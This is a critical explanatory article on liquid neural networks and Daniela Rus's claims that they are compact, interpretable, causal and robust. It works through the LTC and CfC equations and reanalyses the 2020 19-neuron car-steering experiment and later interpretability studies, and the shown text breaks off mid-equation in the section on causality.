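# Daniela Rus on liquid neural networks as compact, interpretable and trustworthy AI

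## What does Daniela Rus claim for liquid neural networks, and how do they work?

Liquid neural networks are small artificial neural networks whose neurons respond faster or slower depending on the input. Each neuron is a differential equation, an equation that gives the rate at which a quantity changes. The form of the equation comes from models of nerve cells in small animals such as *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. Researchers in Austria and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the first version in 2020, and they have used the networks mostly to steer cars and drones. The most prominent advocate of liquid neural networks is Daniela Rus, a roboticist who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

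Rus starts with hardware, because a robot has to carry the computer that runs its software. In the August 2024 Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are Robots About to Level Up?*, she said that today's models are "too big" for that. She added that their mistakes have serious consequences, since even an 8% error rate in a vision system is poor for anything that moves among people. Engineers also can't look inside the models to see what went wrong. In an undated profile, apparently from 2024, on AI2050's *Community Perspective*, published by the research fellowship that supports her, she called it "really impossible to find out how the system makes decisions". She wants machine learning that is "auditable and certifiable".

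Rus has described liquid neural networks in fairly constant terms. In *Liquid Neural Networks* (Hasani and Rus, 2021), a lecture to brain and AI researchers at MIT on 5 October 2021, she promised models "much more compact, much more sustainable, and much more explainable" than deep networks. She spoke first, and Ramin Hasani, then a postdoctoral researcher in her group, gave the rest of the talk. In NOVA's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus* (2026), she compared two networks that steer a car. The liquid network has 19 neurons and a couple of thousand parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while the traditional one has about 100,000 neurons and half a million parameters. She also said that liquid networks are 100 to 1,000 times more energy efficient than traditional models. She cited no measurement for that figure, and the papers that define the networks measure training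 time in minutes, not energy use.

But her emphasis has moved. In Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026), a podcast of 27 May, the host brought up the black-box problem and asked why she had pressed for smaller models. Her answer covered cost, energy, water and delay, but not interpretability. She said a car at 60 miles an hour cannot wait for instructions from a distant data centre.

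These statements contain four claims. The first is that the networks are compact, so that a few dozen neurons can do a job that otherwise takes tens of thousands. The second is that they are interpretable, which Rus explained to Quanta Magazine as being able to work out each neuron's role and turn the network's decisions into a decision tree, a flow chart of simple tests. The third is that they are causal, meaning that they connect cause and effect rather than merely picking up correlations. Hasani made this claim in the 2021 lecture, and Rus later made a stronger version of it to AI2050: "We can also prove that our liquid networks are causal". The fourth is that they are robust under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. Rus's example was a drone that learned to fly to a target in the woods and could then do it in a city.

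Rus tends to derive one of these properties from another. She attributes interpretability to small size, and the drone's ability to cope with the city to causality. Neither inference necessarily holds, because nineteen neurons with loops between them can behave in ways nobody can summarise, and a drone can find its target in a new setting for reasons unrelated to cause and effect.

### Who did the work, and who has a stake in it

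The idea came as much from Vienna as from MIT. According to Science News Explores' *The brain of a tiny worm inspired a new type of AI*, Rus went for a run with Radu Grosu, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Vienna (TU Wien), during a conference. Grosu and his doctoral student Hasani were modelling the worm's nervous system. Rus's group was training a self-driving car with tens of thousands of artificial neurons, and it struck her that the worm managed with far fewer. She recruited Hasani and another of Grosu's students. By then, Mathias Lechner, Hasani, Grosu and two colleagues had already published worm-inspired robot controllers, in 2019, without Rus.

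Hasani set out the approach in his 2020 thesis at TU Wien. AI2050 lists Grosu, Rus and Dieter Haerle of the Austrian research centre KAI as his thesis advisers. Hasani and Lechner share first authorship of the two main technical papers. According to the contribution statement in the later one, *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* (2022), Hasani and Lechner conceived the work, proved theory, ran the research and analysed the data, while Rus helped with the design and "guided and supervised the work". MIT says she "helped invent" the networks, which seems about right.

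Rus also has a commercial interest in liquid neural networks. *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize* (Gordon and Shipps, 2026), an MIT news article of 30 July, names Rus, Hasani, Lechner and Alexander Amini as the founders of Liquid AI, which grew out of this research. The company launched in December 2023 with about $38 million of seed funding. The accounts of its founding do not give the size of Rus's shareholding. The main technical papers predate the company, and the 2022 paper declares no competing interests, but Rus made her statements from 2024 onwards as a founder. In the NOVA interview she called Liquid AI "our young startup", described its partnership with Mercedes, and answered "Absolutely" when the host asked whether innovators should build on liquid models.

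### From an ordinary neuron to a liquid one

A neuron in a standard artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, so the same input always gives the same output. This is a handicap in driving because a single camera frame does not show whether the car is drifting. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one time step to the next, so its output also depends on earlier inputs. The usual example is the LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997.

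Most recurrent networks jump from one state to the next. A continuous-time network has an equation for how fast the state is moving at each moment. The simplest useful one is

dx/dt = −x/τ + S

Here x is the neuron's state, S is the incoming signal and dx/dt is the rate of change of x. The term −x/τ pulls the state back towards zero, more strongly the further away it is. The time constant τ sets how quickly the state settles after the input changes. If S jumps to a new value and stays there, x covers about 63% of the distance to its new resting point in τ and about 95% in 3τ. A neuron with a small τ reacts quickly to both signal and noise, while one with a large τ reacts slowly and smooths out fluctuations.

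In the continuous-time recurrent networks of the 1990s, τ stays the same whatever the input. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, made it vary by choosing a particular form for the signal: S = f·(A − x). Physiologists use the same form for the current that flows through a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. There f stands for how strongly the synapse is active, and A is the voltage towards which it pulls the receiving cell. The pull weakens as the cell approaches that voltage. In the artificial version f is itself a small neural network, which takes in the current input and the states of the neurons, and A is a number that training sets. Putting this S into the equation above and collecting the terms in x gives the liquid time-constant (LTC) equation:

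dx/dt = −[1/τ + f]·x + f·A

The bracket now stands where 1/τ stood before. The neuron therefore has an effective time constant of

τ_sys = τ / (1 + τf)

and because f depends on the input, so does the neuron's speed.

For a neuron with τ = 1 and A = 1 that starts at x = 0, a weak input that makes f = 0.5 gives a time constant of 1/1.5, or 0.67. A strong input that makes f = 4 gives 1/5, or 0.2. The input also moves the resting point, f·A divided by the bracketed term, to 0.33 for the weak input and 0.8 for the strong one. So the strong input sends the neuron further and gets it there more than three times as fast.

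A computer runs this with a program called a solver, which has to divide time into steps. The obvious method, explicit Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the step and adds the result to x, but it works only if the steps are short. With f = 4 and a step of 0.5, the neuron above goes from 0 to 2, then to −1, then to 3.5, and swings ever more widely around its resting point of 0.8. A network with both fast and slow neurons has this problem all the time, because the step for every neuron must be short enough for the fastest one, and mathematicians call its equations stiff.

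Hasani and colleagues wrote a "fused" solver for the purpose. It computes f from the old state but uses the new, still unknown state wherever x appears by itself in the equation. The unknown then sits on both sides, and a line of algebra isolates it:

x_new = (x + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·[1/τ + f])

For the weak input and a step Δt of 0.1 this is 0.05/1.15, or 0.043. For the strong input it is 0.4/1.5, or 0.267.

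| Input strength f | Effective time constant | Resting point | State after 0.1, fused solver | State after 0.1, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.267 | 0.315 |

The fused step lags slightly behind the exact answer, and lags more for the fast neuron, but it stays stable. With a step of 0.5, at which the explicit method failed, it gives 0.57, 0.73 and 0.78, approaching 0.8 as it should.

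In the LTC equation, "liquid" means that the state and, with it, the effective time constant keep changing after training. An LSTM does something comparable, since its gates also use the input to alter how quickly its memory fades. The weights inside f are as frozen after training as those of any other network, and so are τ and A. Rus told Quanta Magazine (2023) that the networks are "able to change their underlying equations based on the input they observe", which is fair in the sense that the coefficient of x changes from moment to moment. Her claim, made most recently to NOVA, that the models "continue to learn after training", whereas most AI models are frozen, goes further than the equation supports.

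The variable response may count against Rus's claim that the networks are interpretable. Kanaka Rajan, a computational neuroscientist at Harvard who did not take part in the research, praised the approach in Science News Explores but warned that such adaptability "might complicate efforts to understand and control" a model's behaviour.

### What the theorems guarantee

A neuron whose speed depends on its input could, in principle, run away when the input grows without limit. Hasani and colleagues proved two theorems to rule this out. The first confines the time constant:

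τ/(1 + τW) ≤ τ_sys ≤ τ

W is the weight that scales f, whose unscaled value lies between 0 and 1. The strong input in the example, with f = 4, therefore needs a W above 4. With W = 5, the time constant could range from 0.17 to 1. The second theorem bounds the state x. Each incoming connection has its own A, and x stays between the lowest and highest of these values, with the range extended to include zero if necessary. This is because when x reaches the top of the range, neither the pull towards zero nor the pull towards A can raise it further. A neuron with A = 1 that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, however strong the input.

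Both proofs assume that f is positive. The same paper gives tanh as a possible choice for f, but tanh ranges from −1 to 1, so the proofs do not cover it. If τ is above 1, tanh can fall below −1/τ. The bracket in the equation then changes sign, and the pull towards zero becomes a push away from it.

Even where the theorems hold, they only limit the size of the network's values. If the output runs from −1 for full left to 1 for full right, a network can steer full left into oncoming traffic and still satisfy the bound. The theorems also don't cover the car's motion, so the car can weave from side to side while every neuron stays within its limits. Bounded output isn't unusual either, since an LSTM's output lies between −1 and 1 by construction.

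Rus's group has a different tool for keeping commands safe, called "barrier net", which she described to Quanta Magazine as a last layer that forces a model's output into a region that the engineers have defined as safe for the task. She says it fits any kind of model, including "a big, huge one", and it does not explain how the model reached its decision. This safety therefore does not depend on the network being liquid, small or interpretable.

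If a few liquid neurons are to replace many ordinary ones, each has to do more, and Hasani and colleagues tried to measure how much more. They took networks with random weights, fed them an input that traces a circle, reduced the neurons' activity to two dimensions and measured the length of the resulting curve. The curves from LTC networks were mostly longer and more tangled than those from two older types of continuous-time network, and the researchers reported "superior expressivity". They also derived a lower bound on the curve's length for each type, but in the 2021 lecture Hasani conceded that networks can't be ranked by comparing these bounds. The experiment is some evidence that LTC neurons can produce a wider range of behavior, but it used untrained networks and did not test how well they could drive a car.

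### Why LTC networks were slow, and how the formula sped them up

LTC networks need extra computing time. The fused solver repeats its step several times for every new input, and training has to work backwards through each repetition. Hasani and colleagues kept all the intermediate states in memory because the alternative, which uses less memory by reconstructing them afterwards, loses accuracy. General-purpose solvers, which choose their own step length, do worse on stiff equations. In one of the paper's tests, such a solver took an average of 81 steps per input for an LTC network, against about 4 for an older continuous-time recurrent network. Hasani and colleagues listed "elevated time and memory complexity" among the limitations. They also warned that LTC networks are not an obvious choice for tasks that depend on events far in the past, because it is hard to carry a training signal back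 that far.

The way out was to replace the solver with a formula. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, the preprint of the 2022 paper, gave the fullest derivation. It begins with a single neuron that has one input I and no connection to itself. In that case f depends only on the input, and textbook methods almost solve the equation. To make the solution tidy, the authors changed the equation slightly, replacing f·A with (1/τ + f)·A. The solution is then

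x(t) = (x(0) − A)·e^(−t/τ − F) + A

where F is the integral of f from the start up to time t. This F is the obstacle, because it depends on the whole history of the input. The authors put f(I)·t in its place, as if the present input had been there all along, and multiplied by a correcting factor f(−I):

x(t) ≈ (x(0) − A)·e^(−[1/τ + f(I)]·t)·f(−I) + A

Since t now appears in the formula, a computer can go straight to any moment in one calculation, with no steps in between.

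Hasani and colleagues proved that the approximation's error is at most |x(0) − A|·e^(−t/τ). For the neuron in the worked example, this bound is tight by t = 3, when it is 0.05. At t = 0.1 it is 0.90, which barely limits the error because the neuron's state can only move between 0 and 1. The bound also measures the distance from the solution of the changed equation, which in theory behaves differently from the original. With a steady input, the example neuron now settles at 1 however strong that input is, whereas the original settled at 0.33 or 0.8. In the published version, they acknowledged that the extra constant "may appear to profoundly alter the dynamics". To test this, they put the parameters of a trained 19-neuron driving network into the formula and compared its output with that of the original on recorded drives. The mean squared error was 0.006, which is reassuring, but only for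 one network on one task.

The network that people actually use moves further from the original. The exponential in the formula dies away so fast that training stalls, so the authors swapped it for σ, a gentler S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and let small neural networks take over from the constants. The result is the closed-form continuous-time (CfC) network:

x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + [1 − σ(−f·t)]·h

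Here f, g and h are three neural networks that share their first layers. The output is a blend of g and h, and where f is positive the blend shifts towards h over time, at a speed set by f. This variable speed is what remains of the liquid time constant. A CfC network is a new recurrent network modelled on the LTC equation, so the two stability theorems about that equation do not automatically apply to it. AI2050 overstates the result when it says the team found "a solution to a century-old mathematics problem", since the formula is approximate and describes a simplified neuron.

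CfC networks are faster than earlier models, but how much faster depends on the comparison. The main claim of the 2022 paper is that they run between one and five orders of magnitude faster than counterparts based on differential equations. The largest gaps are with models developed by other researchers. On hospital records from intensive care, a CfC network needed 0.1 minutes for one pass through the training data, while the slowest of those models needed 22. CfC networks are only about four to ten times faster than LTC networks. In the preprint, Hasani and colleagues report times of 0.1 minutes for CfC and 0.5 for LTC on the hospital records, 0.75 and 2.67 on a puzzle with strings of bits, and 0.08 and 0.78 on the movements of a simulated walker. This makes liquid networks roughly as fast as an ordinary LSTM, which took 0.62 minutes on the puzzle and 0.10 on the walker.

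The AI2050 profile later misreported one of these results. According to the profile, a liquid network predicted deaths in intensive care with 87% accuracy after six seconds of training, while the best alternative reached 85% after more than eight minutes. Those figures match a different experiment in the 2022 paper, in which networks used data from a smartphone's motion sensors to tell walking from sitting or lying. The six seconds are the time for one pass through the data, and training takes many passes. On the intensive-care records, the best CfC variant scored 0.840 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best conventional recurrent network scored 0.836, a difference within the margin of error.

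In discussing the limitations of CfC networks, Hasani and colleagues speculated that inferring causality "might be more straightforward" with the original differential equations than with the closed form. If they are right, the causal part of Rus's case is harder to establish for the version that is fast enough for a small robot.

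## What did the 2020 driving experiment with 19 neurons show?

The 19 neurons that Rus mentions in interviews come from a lane-keeping experiment by researchers at MIT, TU Wien and IST Austria. Lechner, Hasani, Rus and three colleagues published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2020, under the title *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. They reported that a very small liquid network could steer a real car along a private road, and claimed that it showed "superior generalizability", interpretability and robustness compared with much larger networks.

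### The wiring of the controller

The steering network is a neural circuit policy (NCP), a small controller built from LTC neurons in four layers. Sensory neurons take in features of the road image and pass them to interneurons, which feed the command neurons. The command neurons drive a motor neuron, whose state is the steering command. Signals can loop only among the command neurons, which also connect to one another.

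A person chooses the size of each layer and the number of links, and a program then places the links at random. It gives each sensory neuron a fixed number of links to interneurons. If an interneuron has none, the program gives it the average number for its layer. It links interneurons to command neurons in the same way, then joins randomly chosen pairs of command neurons and connects some command neurons to the motor neuron. Each link is equally likely to be positive, which pushes the receiving neuron's state up, or negative, which pushes it down. Training adjusts the strength of the links but adds no new ones. The layers and loops follow the general plan of the worm's nervous system, but the program does not copy the worm's individual connections.

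The NCP in the car had 32 sensory neurons, 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron. The count of 19 excludes the sensory neurons, which only hold the incoming features. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) used the same numbers of interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons in a later simulator test. The NCP had 253 links, compared with the 969 it would have had if each of the 19 neurons received a link from every feature and every neuron, itself included.

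### What the number 19 leaves out

When the paper came out, Rus said the goal was "to massively reduce complexity". The rest of her sentence mentions a new kind of architecture in MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* and interpretability in IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a version of the same announcement. How much the team reduced complexity depends on which part of the system one counts.

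A convolutional front end, made up mainly of five layers of image filters, reduces each camera image from 46,800 numbers (200 by 78 pixels in three colours) to the 32 features that the NCP receives. The front end has 79,420 parameters and the NCP has 1,065, so the 19 neurons hold about 1.3% of the system's parameters.

The team trained the front end and the 19-neuron network together to reduce the same steering error, so the front end learned to pick out whatever helps with steering. Some of the driving skill may well lie there, although Alexander Amini said in MIT CSAIL's announcement that the front end "has nothing to do with the actual steering of the vehicle".

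The team compared the NCP with three other networks. Two were a 64-neuron LSTM and a 64-neuron continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), the older type whose time constants don't depend on the input. Each had a front end of the same design. The third was a convolutional neural network (CNN) adapted from a 2016 design for self-driving cars. It steers from one frame at a time and has no memory.

| Network | Controller neurons | Controller links | Controller parameters | Parameters of the whole system |
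|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 19 | 253 | 1,065 | 80,485 |
| CT-RNN | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 | 85,693 |
| LSTM | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 | 104,317 |
| CNN | no separate controller | – | – | 5,068,900 |

The whole NCP system is 63 times smaller than the CNN. But the LSTM system is 49 times smaller, so most of the saving comes from avoiding one huge layer, not from liquid neurons. That layer in the CNN connects thousands of image features to 1,000 neurons, and those connections account for about 4.9 million of its 5.1 million parameters. The recurrent systems differ modestly in size, with the LSTM system 30% larger than the NCP system and the CT-RNN system 6% larger.

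The gap is wider between the controllers alone. The LSTM has 23 times as many parameters as the NCP, and the CT-RNN has six times as many. Counting links instead gives ratios of 97 and 24, but this overstates the NCP's advantage, because a liquid link needs about four trained numbers and a CT-RNN link needs one. Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020) gave the ratios as 970 and 241, ten times too high. The ratios also depend on how large the team chose to make the other networks. An LSTM with 19 neurons would have only about 4,000 parameters. The researchers trained one on recorded drives, where it did slightly worse than the NCP, but they didn't put it in the car.

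Rus and AI2050 have both compared the 19 neurons with a conventional network of about 100,000. The CNN in this experiment had 1,100 neurons in its fully connected layers. Its total exceeds 100,000 only if every position at which a filter scans the image counts as a neuron. Its first two layers alone then have more than 115,000 neurons, but the NCP's front end begins with the same two layers. If both systems are counted the same way, either the liquid system has 19 neurons and the CNN about 1,100, or both have more than 100,000.

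### Recorded drives and real ones

The team collected training data by fitting a 2015 Toyota Prius with a camera, motion sensors and electronic steering, and having a person drive it. They used the car's speed and rate of turn to calculate how sharply its path curved at each moment, and trained every network to predict this curvature from the images. They chose curvature over steering-wheel angle because the angle needed for a given bend also depends on speed, tyres and road surface. In the car, a short formula converted the predicted curvature into a steering-wheel angle.

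Most of the recordings show straight road, so the team gave bends extra weight in training. They also added artificial shadows to the images because the test track runs through a forest. The recurrent networks learned from sequences of 16 frames, about half a second of driving. Hasani and his colleagues regarded a short memory as an advantage. A driver keeping to a lane doesn't need to recall the road from a minute ago, and a network with a long memory may learn accidental patterns in the recordings. LTC networks have difficulty with events far in the past, but this does little harm in lane keeping.

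The passive test used recordings of about five hours of driving around Boston, on highways, local roads and residential streets, in dry, wet and snowy weather. The team divided the recordings into ten parts, trained each network on nine and measured its error on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

For the active test, the networks steered the car on private roads, which were narrower than the public ones and had no lane markings. None of the networks trained on the Boston recordings, including the NCP, handled these roads well. The researchers therefore recorded 94 minutes of human driving on the test track and trained all the networks for the active test on those recordings alone. MIT CSAIL's announcement gives a different impression, because it describes many hours of Boston traffic videos from which the system learned to "independently handle new situations"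 and then moves on to the real car. But the car drove on roads from its own training data, so the active test is weak evidence for "superior generalizability", and the failed transfer from Boston is evidence against it.

Each run was one lap of the track's outermost loop, counterclockwise. A person brought the car up to 4.47 metres per second, or 16 km/h, and handed the steering to the network. The team recorded a "crash" whenever the car went off the road and someone had to steer it back. Each network drove five laps with clean images.

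The researchers then added random noise to the camera images at variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. These variances correspond to typical disturbances of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55 per pixel, so at the highest level the noise often exceeds half the range from black to white. This is severe, but the noise differs from pixel to pixel, so a network can remove much of it by averaging. Averaging helps less with glare, rain on the lens or a patch of mud, which affect many neighbouring pixels in the same way, sometimes for many frames.

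### The best predictor drove badly

| Network | Error on Boston recordings | Validation error on track recordings | Two crash sites at the highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.17 | 3.70 | left the road |
| NCP | 3.22 | 5.09 | stayed on |
| CT-RNN | 3.43 | 4.62 | stayed on |
| CNN | 4.28 | 6.44 | left the road |

On the Boston recordings, the LSTM had the lowest error and the NCP came a close second. This order means little, because a few large errors dominate the averages and the scores varied by about 4 points between parts of the data. Still, the NCP matched a controller with 23 times as many parameters, which counts in favour of compactness. On recordings from the track, the NCP came third of the four.

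The order changed in the car, where the team reported that the NCP kept to the road better than the other three networks as the noise increased, while the LSTM did not drive properly under disturbance. At two places the team examined closely, the LSTM and the CNN left the road at the highest noise level, but the NCP and the CT-RNN got through. Lechner said in the announcement that noise "became an insurmountable problem for other deep neural networks", but the CT-RNN evidently handled it at these two places.

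A plausible explanation for the reversal is that errors build up only when the network is steering. In a passive test, the human driver's steering determines the next image, so a network's mistake doesn't affect it. When the network steers, a small mistake moves the car slightly out of position, and the next image is a little less like the training data. The next prediction may then be worse. The team thought recurrent networks were especially vulnerable to this because they rely so heavily on what came before. Low error on recorded driving is therefore a poor guide to safety on the road, which may be the experiment's most useful result.

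The case for the NCP's robustness therefore rests on the active test, which was small. The description of the method gives two laps per network at each noise level, but the chart of crashes gives three. Every network faced the same noise pattern, which made the comparison fair but doesn't show how they would handle a different one. The team seems to have driven with only one trained network of each type, so the results may partly reflect luck in training. They also chose by hand which saved version of each network to use, weighing its validation error against how well they expected it to generalise.

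The training settings are another weak point. The researchers chose them informally on the Boston data and acknowledged that an exhaustive search would have taken too much computing time. They found that the NCP did better with a slow learning rate for the front end and a fast one for the controller, while the other networks used a single rate throughout. With similar tuning, the LSTM might have driven better.

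Even if the NCP was more robust, the active test doesn't show why, because it changed the type of neuron, the number of neurons and the wiring all at once. Lechner called the resistance to noise "a direct consequence of the novel neural model and the architecture". In the same announcement, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, credited simplicity. The passive test offers one clue. When the team replaced the NCP's sparse wiring with full connections, its error on the Boston recordings rose from 3.22 to 5.18. It also fitted its training data much worse, so liquid neurons without the sparse wiring were at a disadvantage in this task.

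NCP wiring also helps ordinary neurons. In the simulator test by Farsang and colleagues, who include Rus and Hasani, a fully connected CT-RNN with 64 neurons left the road in 68% of summer runs at a noise variance of 0.2. A CT-RNN of the same size with NCP wiring left the road in 5% of runs, and the 19-neuron liquid network did so in 11%.

### Attention maps and single neurons

The team also drew attention maps, using a method called VisualBackProp, to see which parts of the road each network relied on. The method averages the activity of all the filters in the deepest layer, enlarges the result to the size of the previous layer, multiplies it by that layer's average, and repeats this back to the first layer. Bright areas in the final map mark pixels that activated filters at every stage.

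The NCP's maps were brightest at the road's horizon. The LSTM's were mostly brightest at the roadsides but shifted with the light, the CT-RNN's were inconsistent, and the CNN's were bright at the roadsides and dark on the road itself. To measure stability, the researchers used a similarity index to compare maps with and without noise over 200 frames. The NCP's maps changed least. The researchers took this as a sign that the NCP had learned the proper causes of steering, though that inference needs a separate argument.

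These maps describe the front end, with its 79,420 parameters, and not the 19 liquid neurons. The NCP's front end had a learning rate of 0.000025, while the LSTM's had a rate 20 times higher, 0.0005. The NCP's steadier maps could come from slower learning as much as from its controller. The team could have checked this by training the LSTM's front end at the lower rate, but they reported no such test.

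The researchers plotted the activity of all 19 of the controller's neurons on a map of the track. One interneuron became active in left turns and another in right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns. They also plotted how each neuron's speed of response changed along the road, and found that the motor neuron responded more smoothly in bends. The network's small size helps here, because it is hard to imagine anyone doing this by eye for thousands of neurons.

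The team then used principal component analysis to look for a few combined signals that account for most of the variation in each network's activity. A single signal accounted for 92% of the variation in the NCP, 83% in the CNN, 60% in the CT-RNN and 51% in the LSTM. The NCP may have scored higher than the CT-RNN and LSTM partly because it has 19 neurons and they have 64. The CNN's high score is also a reason to be cautious about treating this measure as evidence of interpretability, since Rus calls that kind of network a black box.

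### One task on a quiet road

The network only kept the car in its lane. It did not control the speed, and it did not have to handle traffic or junctions or choose a route. The Boston recordings contained few such situations because the team had cut out lane changes, crossings and congestion. In a full self-driving system, the NCP would be one component among many, which is roughly how Synced described it.

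Later accounts have confused this experiment with another. The interviewer for AI2050 told Rus that in 2020 her students' 19-neuron network had steered a Lexus along a 1 km private road at 30 km/h and beaten a much larger network. The interviewer dated the report to 15 November 2022. The 2020 car was a Prius going about half as fast, and the paper came out in October 2020. The Lexus, the distance and the speed come from a later test, which Hasani and colleagues described in their CfC paper of 15 November 2022. For that test they trained several CfC variants, an NCP, an LSTM and a CNN on three hours of rural driving, and all of them completed the lane-keeping task.

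## Are liquid networks interpretable and causal?

Rus attributes the interpretability of liquid networks to their small size, but she and her colleagues have also argued that size is not enough. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, including Hasani and Rus, 2023) points out that when several neurons share one behaviour, it is hard to interpret any of them "even with a small number of neurons". Ideally, each neuron would stand for one recognisable behaviour, and the paper introduces a way to measure how close a network comes to this.

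### Reading rules from neurons

The researchers run a trained network and record, at each moment, the activity of every neuron they want to interpret and the true state of the robot. For a car in its lane, they focused on its distance from the lane centre and its angle to the road. They then fit a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the state. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "at most 0.2 metres from the centre and at most 0.1 radians off course". The true state isn't available when the robot is in use, so a second tree infers from the neuron's activity which rule probably applies.

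The main score is the mutual information gap. For each rule, the researchers calculate how much each neuron's activity reveals about whether the rule holds, then subtract the second-highest figure from the highest. If the best neuron removes 60% of the uncertainty and the second-best removes 20%, the gap is 0.4. They correct for overlap between rules and average the result over all rules. They also count the rules per neuron and the conditions per rule, because an earlier study found that people spend longer on larger explanations.

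They compared six networks on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-legged robot run, and driving. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler relative of the LSTM, and the state of an ODE-RNN follows a differential equation between inputs. The fully connected network has no memory. These are the results for driving:

| Network | Mutual information gap | Rules per neuron | Conditions per rule | Inferred conditions that were true |
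|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.39 | 4.12 | 2.00 | 60% |
| LSTM | 0.20 | 4.25 | 2.06 | 52% |
| GRU | 0.16 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 62% |
| ODE-RNN | 0.16 | 5.25 | 2.24 | 55% |
| CfC | 0.14 | 5.50 | 2.43 | 55% |
| Fully connected | 0.14 | 4.88 | 2.36 | 54% |

The NCP's gap is twice that of the next-best network, and its neurons' rules contradict one another least often. But the GRU's explanations are slightly smaller than the NCP's, and the CfC network, which is also liquid, has the largest explanations of the six. So being liquid does not by itself make a network easy to interpret.

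The driving scores have no error bars. For the other two tasks, Wang and colleagues trained each network five times, and the NCP led by much less on the gap measure, with 0.37 against 0.31 for the ODE-RNN on the pendulum and 0.22 against 0.19 on the running robot. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. The evidence that the NCP has smaller explanations is stronger. On the running robot it needed 3.9 rules per neuron, while the others needed 5.6 or more.

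Nobody tested whether these rules helped people understand the networks better. The rules can also use only quantities that the researchers chose in advance, measured at a single moment. If a neuron responds to shadows on the road, a decision tree built only on the car's position and angle will not reveal it. A rule also cannot express that the car has been drifting left for a second.

The last column of the table matters most for auditing. When the researchers inferred a rule from an NCP neuron's activity, only 60% of the rule's conditions were true of the car at that moment. Choosing at random between each condition and its opposite would be right 50% of the time.

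Rus told Quanta Magazine that her group could turn a network's decisions into a decision tree, but for driving, Wang and colleagues built a separate tree for each of the NCP's eight command neurons. These trees describe when each neuron is active. They don't reproduce the steering, and they leave out the interneurons and the convolutional front end.

Still, single neurons can be informative. In the running robot, one NCP neuron was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip forward, so engineers could monitor it for signs of failure. In the pendulum task, the researchers found interpretable neurons in the other networks too.

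### Liquid equation or sparse wiring?

The CfC network in this comparison lacked the NCP's sparse wiring, which may explain its poor scores. In a 2024 simulator study, Farsang and colleagues separated the effect of wiring from that of the synapse model. They compared two kinds of synapse. In a chemical synapse, the strength of the connection depends on the incoming signal, which gives the LTC equation. In an electrical synapse, the strength is fixed, so the time constant is fixed too, which gives an ordinary CT-RNN. They tested each model with NCP wiring and with dense wiring, in which every neuron connects to every other.

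The researchers measured interpretability by calculating how closely each neuron's activity followed the bends in the road, ignoring the sign of the correlation, and averaging over all neurons. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Neurons and wiring | Match with road, summer | Match with road, winter | Summer runs off the road, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 LTC, sparse | 0.66 | 0.64 | 11% |
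| 19 LTC, dense | 0.66 | 0.70 | 18% |
| 19 CT-RNN, sparse | 0.65 | 0.63 | 20% |
| 64 CT-RNN, sparse | 0.57 | 0.52 | 5% |
| 64 CT-RNN, dense | 0.40 | 0.32 | 68% |

Either liquid neurons or sparse wiring seems to be enough. Liquid neurons match the road equally well with or without sparse wiring, and ordinary neurons with sparse wiring do almost as well. Only the dense network of ordinary neurons does badly. But its size may contribute to that result, because it is larger than the liquid networks and Farsang and colleagues did not test a dense CT-RNN with 19 neurons.

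*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) later filled this gap by comparing nine kinds of densely wired network, each with 19 neurons. The CT-RNN scored 0.39 in summer and 0.32 in winter, almost the same as the 64-neuron version. The LTC network scored 0.67 and 0.66, and an LSTM scored 0.45 and 0.43. The liquid equation therefore does make neurons in a dense network easier to relate to the road, which is the best evidence that the equation itself contributes to interpretability.

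Farsang and Grosu also tested neurons with a second liquid quantity, capacitance, which likewise affects how fast a cell responds. Combining it with chemical synapses raised the winter score to 0.77 in the best case, but combining it with electrical synapses left the scores between 0.43 and 0.53.

Network size also affects interpretability. Farsang and Grosu considered giving the simpler networks more neurons to equalise the number of parameters, but found that this made them less interpretable. They suggested that when a network has fewer neurons, each one has to learn something more meaningful. This supports Rus's emphasis on small networks, although it applies to any small network, not only liquid ones.

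However, the match with the road is a limited measure. If all 19 neurons copied the steering command, the network would score close to 1, but an engineer would learn nothing about how it arrived at the command. Wang and colleagues looked for a division of labour between neurons, which is closer to what Rus promises. But they did not test a sparse network of ordinary neurons, so it is unclear whether the NCP's high mutual information gap comes from its equation or its wiring.

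### What the researchers mean by "causal"

A causal model, in the usual sense, predicts what would happen if someone intervened and set a quantity to a new value, as well as which quantities tend to go together. For example, a barometer can help predict a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause one.

In the original LTC paper, Hasani and colleagues listed causality as "an exciting future research direction". They noted that their equation resembles a dynamic causal model, a tool that neuroscientists introduced in 2003 to infer from brain scans how regions of the brain influence one another. Its usual form is

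dx/dt = (a + b·I)·x + c·I

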